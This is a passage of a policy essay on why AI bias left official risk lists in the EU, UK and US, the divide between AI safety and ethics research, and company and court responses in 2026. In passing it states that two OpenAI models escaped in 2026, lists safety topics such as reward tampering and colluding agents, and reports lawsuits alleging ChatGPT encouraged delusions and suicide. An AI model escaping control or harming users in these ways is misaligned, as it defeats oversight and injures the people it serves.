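Under the third draft, a company had to define risk tiers for each mandatory risk, including a tier it would treat as unacceptable, but not for other risks. CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that outside assessors would examine only the risks the company itself had identified. If a company decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model, the assessors did not have to question that decision. The company still had to document its choice of risks in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises compliance with these rules.

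### The argument about capabilities

The drafters said they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the removed risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better.

The capability argument comes from Article 3(65) of the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The drafters read the phrase about capabilities as a condition that every risk must meet first. By that reading, sexist hiring does not qualify, however many people it affects, because hiring software marked down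 women's applications long before anyone built a frontier model.

CDT relied on the other half of the definition, which names fundamental rights, and on Recital 110 in the Act's preamble. The recital lists harmful bias and discrimination among the things these models can cause, and treats systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. If thousands of companies build on one model, its bias can affect far more people even if it is no more biased than earlier models. *Human rights are universal, not optional*, published by Tech Policy Press, likewise argued that large-scale adoption can be enough to create the risk, and that the harm is already happening.

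Politicians who had negotiated the Act sided with CDT. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the commissioner responsible for technology, they wrote that voluntary treatment of these risks "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the deal between the European Parliament, national governments and the Commission. Their recollection is good evidence of what they wanted, but they also agreed to the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". In EU law, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The text therefore gives the drafters a reasonable case. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) blames the Act itself, calling the tie between systemic risk and high-impact capabilities a conceptual error.

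The drafters' weak point is consistency. The second draft's list included discrimination, and they had already named specificity to high-impact capabilities as one of the considerations behind that list. The law did not change between December and March, so the drafters must have changed how strictly they read it.

They also seem to have applied the strict reading unevenly. Harmful manipulation stayed on the list, yet Hackenburg and colleagues found later that year that training and prompting affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. Meanwhile, CDT cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against it. That research covers only one kind of prejudice, but it is the sort of evidence the capability test calls for.

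Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, criticised the list for a different reason. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted cyberattacks as a concrete and measurable risk, but suggested making weapons, manipulation and loss of control optional until the next review because the evidence for them was too weak. It called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario", a judgement that looks poor now that two of OpenAI's models have escaped, in 2026. Small developers of open models would also have struggled to pay for the tests, so the company had an interest in a shorter list. Still, if the list had been based on measured harm in early 2025, the case for including discrimination would have been stronger than the case for most of the risks that stayed.

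In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups objected that the draft departed from international consensus, because the scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio recognised risks to fundamental rights. Bengio was also one of the code's chairs. The two documents are compatible, because a scientific report can cover any risk of general-purpose AI, while the code had to follow a legal definition. But Bengio's role in both makes it hard to attribute the change to ignorance of bias or indifference to it among the drafters.

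Others suspected lobbying. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers worried about pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration, and the companies had recently lobbied harder against parts of the Act. The timing fits this explanation. But the drafters kept the risks that Hugging Face considered impossible for small developers to assess, and they would probably have dropped some of those too if they had only wanted to please industry.

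### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters pointed to the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its two main laws on digital platforms. A practical reason for this division is that a company that trains a general-purpose model cannot know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to rank job applicants, while the customer does. The Act therefore classes recruitment as a high-risk use and puts duties on the companies that supply and use recruitment systems.

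CDT found gaps in each of these laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, not to the models inside them. A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information, which may not help if the bias is in another company's model. Only public authorities and some private organisations must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. The Digital Services Act requires such assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act does not require them.

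The draft code made matters worse by not requiring model developers to share much about their training data with companies that build on their models. A recruitment firm could therefore be responsible for a bias that it did not create, cannot remove and lacks the information to find. The Commission added to the uncertainty in November 2025 by proposing to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

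Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, compared general-purpose models to car engines. She argued that regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses it. The comparison suits faults that a model carries into every product better than it suits bias that depends on the task, since a model may summarise CVs fairly and still rank them unfairly. Europe approves whole vehicles as well as their parts, and bias seems to need checks on both the model and the products that use it.

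The third draft removed the specific requirement to test for discriminatory or racist content, but the Act's general duty to assess systemic risks remained, and the drafters wrote that a gap in the code did not release companies from it. Some descriptions of the draft overstated the change. DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) reports that the newspaper de Volkskrant concluded that the companies behind systems like ChatGPT would no longer have to test for such content. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament, came closer to the real difficulty when she complained of a "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria", because a company could apply all the criteria in good faith and still test nothing.

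### What the final code still requires

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is the part of the final code on systemic risk, a company has to do more than assess the four specified risks. It must also search for others in three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose, using five types of risk that include risks to fundamental rights. Non-discrimination is one of the examples it must draw on.
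2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The possible sources include "discriminatory bias" and capabilities that could cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.

If the company decides that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model, it has to write scenarios of how the harm could occur, run evaluations, set criteria for an acceptable level of risk and keep the model off the market until the risk meets them. If the company decides it is not, it has no further duties under the code for that risk.

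"Optional" is therefore slightly misleading for the final version, because companies must consider discrimination, though they may then set it aside. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes this search as a way for fundamental rights to re-enter the assessment. But discrimination is then subject to the same filter that removed it in March, because the code lists specificity to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. In a statement published with the code, the chairs called this the core of the Act's definition and urged the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

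OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026 suggests how companies use this discretion. It covers the four specified risks but not discrimination. The code still covers one narrow form of discriminatory harm, because its entry on manipulation includes exploiting people based on protected characteristics.

Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who chaired the European Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the final text as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would be put into practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

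### Britain sends bias to another programme

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme possibility that humanity loses control of AI completely.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle wrote that his department was addressing those issues through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports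 new ways to reduce bias, and a programme on AI assurance (methods for checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly).

Kyle kept the most extreme risks from the 2023 remit. He cited the Bengio report, which civil society groups would later use against the European drafters, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country could not safely ignore them. He was describing "loss of control", though he did not use the phrase.

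Kyle wrote of "the most serious risks", but severity alone cannot explain what he included. A typical fraud is far from catastrophic. Fraud is a national problem because there are so many cases, and biased decisions could be added up in the same way. Most of the harms he chose are deliberate acts that police or security agencies already deal with. The letter also announced a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. The European drafters grouped the harms differently, and their third draft put child sexual abuse material on the same optional list as discrimination.

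Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the institute's scope. He warned that harms it had promised to tackle through the institute might now go unaddressed. The budgets support his warning. The government opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge in October 2023 with up to £400,000, while the task force that became the institute had started with £100 million, 250 times as much. The smaller fund could pay for a few useful projects, but not for testing frontier models before their release, which was the institute's distinctive job.

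In Kyle's defence, British discrimination law does not depend on the institute. Someone who loses a job because of a biased algorithm can still sue under the Equality Act if they find out what happened. The institute did not give up every social question either, since Hackenburg was working there when the large study of political persuasion came out.

Some of the suspicion came from the timing. Three days before Kyle's announcement, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that American AI would remain free of ideological bias. Kyle's pairing of bias with freedom of speech also sounds American. The timing and wording are weak evidence of American pressure, because the institute had already done much of its testing on security-related capabilities under its old name.

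### The United States gives "bias" a new meaning

American guidance used to treat bias as an ordinary risk of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary risk management framework in 2023 and a companion document on generative AI in 2024. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) lists the companion document's 12 categories of risk, which include "harmful bias and homogenization" as well as data privacy, environmental impacts and information about weapons. The categories are in roughly alphabetical order, so their order doesn't indicate severity.

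In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change from its 2023 framework. Taken literally, this instruction would leave the references to bias in place, because the framework lists fairness, with harmful bias under control, as a characteristic of trustworthy AI and mentions DEI mostly in guidance on the workforce that manages risk. A year after the plan, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* still included bias among the generative AI categories it presented to auditors.

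Three presidential orders went further than the plan. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. This matters especially for AI because a model has no intentions for a court to examine, so unequal results are usually the main evidence of its bias. On the day the Action Plan was released, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and described DEI as a destructive ideology. In a third order, in December, he objected that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

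Under these orders bias is still a problem, but the word covers different cases. In earlier debates the standard example was a system that marked down black or female applicants. The July order's example was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its pictures. Google's Gemini model had done something similar, producing racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era, and in February 2024 Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Google had overcorrected, and the administration's complaint about accuracy was fair, but the case is very little evidence of whether hiring systems discriminate.

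The American AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, went through a similar change. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new agreement for the institute's research partners had dropped AI safety and fairness and added the reduction of "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on the security of foreign systems. In September the center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The Action Plan had asked for tests of this kind, so the administration was evidently willing to measure slanted and false output when the model came from a rival country.

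Someone who applies a severity test asks the same question about every harm, such as how many people it could kill, so political opponents who accept the test should mostly reach the same answers. Such a test does not seem to explain the three subjects that the Action Plan removed. Climate change would pass almost any threshold based on deaths, although AI's contribution to it is small so far. All three are subjects that Democrats tend to worry about more than Republicans do.

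The two kinds of decision also differ in what could reverse them. OpenAI's criteria imply that the company should start tracking a harm if new evidence shows that the harm meets them. A study of hiring software is unlikely to restore a reference that officials removed because they regard it as ideology, but an election might. Severity tests also involve political choices, since somebody decided to count deaths and property damage but not lost rights.

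### Denied, assigned or optional

All these decisions are domain contraction, but they have different consequences for anyone who wants bias back on a list.

Officials deny a harm when they reject the claim that a condition is wrong. The American orders on disparate impact come closest to this. The administration accepts that deliberate discrimination is illegal, but it gives little weight to unequal results, the form algorithmic bias usually takes. Campaigners therefore have to persuade it that unequal results are a problem. Best thought that they normally don't have to make this argument when a problem falls under an accepted category.

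Kyle accepted that bias was a harm but assigned it to other parts of his department. In Gusfield's terms, he moved political responsibility for it. After such a move, critics can check whether the new body has the money, expertise and access to models that the old one had. Here the new body has far less money, and it is an innovation fund, which cannot replace a testing laboratory.

The final European code requires a developer to consider discrimination but lets it judge whether the risk counts as systemic, and the developer saves the cost of testing if it decides that the risk does not. The drafters also left part of the problem to other laws, which they expected to cover what the code left out. Under this arrangement, a model developer can say that the companies using its model are responsible for bias, and those companies can reply that the bias came with the model.

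### Whether bias can be catastrophic

One possible defense of all three exclusions is that bias, however unjust, cannot cause a catastrophe. Some definitions of catastrophe make that almost automatically true. California's law counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident, and biased decisions rarely cause such harm all at once.

Suppose ten million people from one ethnic group apply for jobs in a year, and a biased screening model cuts their chance of an interview from 10 percent to 9 percent. They lose 100,000 interviews. If one interview in five leads to a job paying $50,000, they also lose 20,000 jobs and $1 billion in pay. That loss equals California's financial threshold, but it would not count under the law, because lost pay is not property damage and there was no single incident. Most of the jobs would go to other applicants, so the economy as a whole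 might lose very little. A test based only on total damage will tend to miss discrimination, because the main wrong is that the losses fall on one group.

Discrimination can also affect one person differently when many employers use the same model. A qualified applicant might apply to ten employers, each with a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same model and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is 30 percent. Real employers fall between these two cases. The calculation shows why NIST put bias and homogenization in one category, and it supports the argument that a widely used model can create a risk that a single prejudiced employer could not.

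A scandal in the Netherlands shows how serious such harm can become. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and for part of that time it used a risk-scoring algorithm that gave people without Dutch nationality a higher score. Many families fell deep into debt, and the authorities took more than a thousand of their children into care. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and compensation has since cost billions of euros. Harsh repayment rules and hostile officials did much of the damage, but a relatively simple algorithm used by a single agency contributed to it.

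*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises the worry, arguing that the most likely insidious risks come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains. Some philosophers go further and argue that accumulated harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. Harms accumulate only if each one outlasts the decision that caused it or makes another more likely. Bias can do this, for example when a refused loan damages someone's credit record and another model then uses that record. But journalists also expose biased systems, victims sue and developers retrain their models, all of which can slow or stop the accumulation. The Dutch scandal lasted for years before it ended.

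CDT answered the severity argument differently. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and CDT asked the drafters to weigh the two explicitly. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people averages ten deaths a year. Discrimination is close to certain, so it could reasonably rank above some rare attacks. It could not rank above extinction on the same calculation, because a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing 8.2 billion people averages 8.2 million deaths a year. Someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero will get a very different ranking.

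The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers significant harm that can spread at scale, including harm to fundamental rights. The harm does not have to be capable of killing everyone, and nobody has described a convincing way for bias alone to do that. Widespread discrimination by a model used in thousands of products would arguably meet this part of the definition. The drafters' main objection was that less capable models discriminate too.

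## What ownership rests on and who holds it now

The officials who took bias off their lists in 2025 could do so without persuading AI ethics scholars, because they decided what the lists contained. Authority over a public problem depends on resources as well as arguments. In AI, a group that wants to define the danger needs venues that certify its experts, money to employ them, allies in the bodies that write rules, and access to the models. Researchers have measured publishing in some detail, but the evidence on money, staff and access is much weaker.

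### Who publishes with whom

AI ethics has two dedicated peer-reviewed conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, and much of its latest work appears on company websites and online forums. Ethics scholars would have the stronger claim to ownership if it rested on peer review alone.

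Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped who writes with whom in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords in 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They then used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They labelled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. Finally, they pooled each person's papers and labelled the person in the same way.

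To write these lists, Roytburg and Miller had to settle some of the boundary questions that divide the two camps. They put misinformation, deepfakes and job automation under ethics, and misuse and arms races under safety. A few of the safety keywords, such as "testing" and "validation", could appear in almost any technical paper. They also defined AI safety for the language model as the technical work of making advanced systems robust and reliable, so their safety group probably includes many people who have never written about extinction.

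The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers. A shortage of publications therefore cannot explain why the ethics scholars' main concern disappeared from official lists.

The main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection took place within one field or the other. This figure looks odd because it is higher than that of either group. Safety researchers had 73.5 percent of their collaborations with each other, and ethics researchers 68.2 percent. It also looks odd because 51 percent of the 4,564 people were labelled "mixed", so it is unclear which field they belonged to.

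The overall figure is higher than either group's own figure because a collaboration across the divide lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total. Suppose that 100 collaborations cross the divide. Safety researchers would then have about 277 collaborations among themselves (73.5 percent of 377), and ethics researchers about 214 (68.2 percent of 314). In total, 491 of the 591 collaborations, or 83.1 percent, would be within a field.

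The mixed authors are a more serious difficulty. The three percentages fit together exactly when everyone counted is on one side or the other. Leaving out the mixed authors would achieve that, but it would also make the result meaningless, because collaborations across the divide would be zero by definition. Someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have written a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have used looser labels for this calculation, most likely by placing mixed authors on the side towards which their papers leaned. Their description of the collaborators as "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" cannot be right.

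The method also makes co-authors look more alike than they are, because the paper they wrote together helps determine both of their labels. If researchers each wrote three papers and chose the field of each by coin toss, two who shared one paper would get the same label 62.5 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent that chance alone would suggest. Roytburg and Miller tested their result against a baseline in which labels were shuffled at random among authors. Shuffling removes this effect from the baseline, but not from their 83.1 percent figure.

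Roytburg and Miller also report that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their results table gives this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure barely fell, to 86.4 percent. A few prolific people connect this network however it is divided, so we can learn very little from the result about safety and ethics in particular.

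The evidence from distances between researchers is also mixed. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the field labels were randomized. But they could connect only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. At seven steps, the separation between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

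The study still supports the more modest claim that most people who publish repeatedly on these subjects work mainly with others on their own side, and the labelling method probably does not fully explain this pattern. It does not show that the two communities are closed to each other. Only 9.5 percent of papers were mixed, compared with 51 percent of repeat authors, which suggests that people move between the subjects more often than they combine them in one paper. Broad keywords may also have inflated the 51 percent figure.

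### What each field studies

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, compares the subjects of AI ethics and safety papers instead of who collaborated on them. The 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. Of the 1,780 safety papers, 383 come from an earlier survey, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered the other 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

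The researchers listed 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three risks. The coder did this twice, first using only the list for the paper's own field and then using both lists. In the second round, papers could receive labels from the other field's list, which shows where the fields overlap. Because one person did all the coding, it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed.

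Several risks belonged almost entirely to one field. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to algorithms that manage workers, data collected without consent, environmental inequity, and people who cannot challenge an automated decision. Safety researchers were almost alone in studying AI systems that improve themselves, agents that collude, tampering with the signals that reward a system during training, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

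Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven shared risks:

- systems that nobody can interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- opaque training data
- data that changes after training
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers often want different things from work on the same risk. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure. Malicious use appears in ethics research mainly from 2024 onwards, after the companies had already listed it as a catastrophic risk.

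The choice of sources limits these comparisons. The two collections are nearly equal in size because of how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled them, so their sizes don't indicate which field is bigger. The ethics collection leaves out journals, and so much of the work in law and philosophy. The safety collection includes company papers that have not been peer reviewed, so some of the contrast may reflect differences between conferences and companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded "sociotechnical" AI safety, the approach that Lazar and Nelson had called for. The study probably understates the overlap between the fields, because they are most likely to overlap in that work.

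One of their findings bears directly on ownership. The two collections have been growing more alike, mostly because safety papers have been moving towards the average ethics paper, while ethics papers have not moved towards safety in the same way. To measure this, they used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how close the two collections were in each year.

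Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI writing tools explain part of the apparent convergence, because they make researchers' prose more similar. Even if the subjects really are converging, ethics scholars might not benefit. Safety researchers who take up fairness or accountability widen their own field, and could become the recognised experts on those subjects without citing the people who studied them first.

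The same paper distinguishes four ways of handling the dispute, and with it the question of ownership. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side, which challenges its right to define the problem. Much of the argument over TESCREAL fits this pattern. In disengagement, people refuse to discuss the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality, so whoever already holds authority keeps it. In compartmentalised coexistence, the groups divide the subject, so that one handles fairness and the other alignment. This leaves nobody responsible for problems in between. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, in which people state their differences openly and work together on selected problems. They concede that confrontation may be more useful where a compromise would weaken regulation.

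### Money

Ethics scholars have long said that existential-risk advocates have more money. Bristow and colleagues record complaints that these advocates are better organised, recruit students more effectively and get sympathetic people into influential positions. They add that some on the safety side dispute any imbalance.

The complaint about money was well founded in 2021. That year the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Gebru's institute, DAIR, opened that December with $3.7 million from several foundations. Buterin's donation was about 180 times as large, though it was an exceptional gift and these are only two organisations.

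The funding picture has since become less clear. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest. In October 2025, a similar group launched Humanity AI to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, education and labour. On the safety side, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, offered about $40 million in early 2025 for technical safety research alone.

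These sums cannot be compared directly. Humanity AI's $100 million a year will fund a good deal of work outside AI ethics research, and the $40 million was for one call for proposals among several kinds of safety grant. Foundations do not sort their grants by camp, and some projects would fit in either. The figures show that foundations now spend substantial sums on the social effects of AI, but they do not show which camp has more funding in 2026.

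Both may matter less than the companies. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to medical research and what it called "AI resilience". That is 50 times the Humanity AI pledge, though some of it will go to medical research and the foundation set no deadline. AI companies also employ many safety researchers, and their salaries don't appear in any count of philanthropy.

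### Staff in government

The best-known claim about staff dates from October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in Washington. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed the fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics saw an attempt to shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to the risk of extinction. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what to think.

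The placements did happen, and a legislator with no technical staff may well rely on a fellow who arrives free of charge. Showing that the fellows changed a policy is much harder, because it would take evidence of what an office intended before a fellow came and what it did afterwards, and few offices leave such records.

Existential-risk advocates were also appointed to senior posts. In April 2024 the US government made Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute. But ethics scholars had held powerful posts before that. Alondra Nelson led the White House science office for much of 2022, while it was preparing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which made protection from algorithmic discrimination one of its five principles.

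Neither camp kept its gains. The Blueprint was not binding, and the next administration renamed the institute and narrowed its purpose, much as Britain had done with its own. People in official posts can define a problem only as long as their superiors want them to, so holding such posts is a weaker basis for ownership than either camp's critics tend to assume.

### Access to models

Companies decide who may examine their most capable models and how closely. An outsider can test a released model for bias by submitting thousands of invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Finding out where the bias came from may require access to the training data or the model's internal workings, and testing an unreleased model requires the company's permission.

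Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers rarely trace the circuits inside language models or monitor the models' written reasoning. Unequal access might help explain this, but anyone can download an open-weight model and study its circuits, so differences in training and interest probably explain much of it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has unilaterally committed to this and has begun working with some evaluators. They could considerably reduce the companies' information advantage. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company chooses whom to admit and can end it, and an evaluator assigned to study loss of control has no particular reason to look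 for discrimination.

### Company leaders ask for limits

By late 2026 the most prominent people warning of an AI catastrophe were running AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption among the risks. His short list omits bias and misinformation. It closely resembles the lists in company frameworks, except that it adds economic disruption, which ethics scholars had raised for years under the heading of labour.

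Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

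Amodei rejects a general pause as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This position conflicts with the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. Amodei also argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on developers' choices. Ethics scholars have made a similar argument about developers' responsibility, but they concluded that others should hold developers to account. Amodei also saw developers' influence on the risk as a reason to start a company that could build AI carefully and draw its rivals into a "Race to the Top".

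On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

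Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A lower score means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

The choice of measure also limits which dangers the rules can cover. Perplexity does not measure whether a model discriminates, misleads voters or harms a lonely user, and a model could even lower its score by reproducing the prejudices in its training text more faithfully. If perplexity works for slowing down superintelligence, these gaps are no reason to avoid using it for that purpose. But if governments used it as the general measure of how dangerous a model is, they would miss the harms that AI ethics scholars study.

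Company leaders also compete with their own employees for authority. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei acknowledged part of this and wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks.

### "Regulatory capture"

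David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". He meant that large companies want rules that smaller ones cannot afford, a narrower complaint than the usual one that an industry has come to control the agency that regulates it. VandeHei and Allen quote his reasoning that a large laboratory can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, especially if it sells a single family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

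The economics of Sacks's objection is sound. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, they take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 billion and all the revenue of a company with sales of $20 million. But the smaller company would have to pay only if the law covered it. California's law places its main duties on large developers, and a federal law could do the same. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against rules for every model but weak against rules for a handful of frontier companies. Exempting small models also carries a risk, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

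Amodei clearly has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for slowing it down, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. That is the better question, because a warning can be self-interested and still be correct. Drunk driving was dangerous even though alcohol producers had their own reasons to support Mothers Against Drunk Drivers.

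Karpf and Sacks both distrust Amodei's plan but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Karpf thinks regulation can steer the market away from the worst outcomes. Sacks prefers product liability to a system of official approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks left safety to the developers and said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

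In Gusfield's terms, both sides try to place political responsibility on somebody else. Amodei says that only a law can bind every company, so Congress has to act. Sacks replies that the companies build the systems, so they should make them safe. In *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), PBS News described the companies' warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September. VandeHei and Allen found that Congress had passed no new law by early December.

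This result casts some doubt on the view that company leaders now own the problem. They can get wide press coverage for their definition, but ownership also requires an audience that defers to them. In October, a month before the leaders repeated their warnings, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that politicians were losing patience with AI leaders and had begun to see them as a political liability.

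### Attorneys general and the courts

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

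The attorneys general define the danger as a product that its maker sold as safe and that injured its users. Neither camp had made this central to its case. The victims are individual customers, who may come from any social group, and each injury falls far below the thresholds in the companies' frameworks and in California's law.

Bereaved parents have done much to establish this definition. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT. Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Like Candy Lightner in her earlier campaign, these parents have an authority that does not depend on credentials.

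Unlike either camp, courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, question its staff under oath and award damages. But a court can deal with a harm only if someone brings a case, and usually only after the harm has happened. Liability is therefore a poor answer to extinction, since nobody would be left to bring a case. It is also a weak deterrent against smaller catastrophes, because a company can lose at most what it owns. If a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $500 million.

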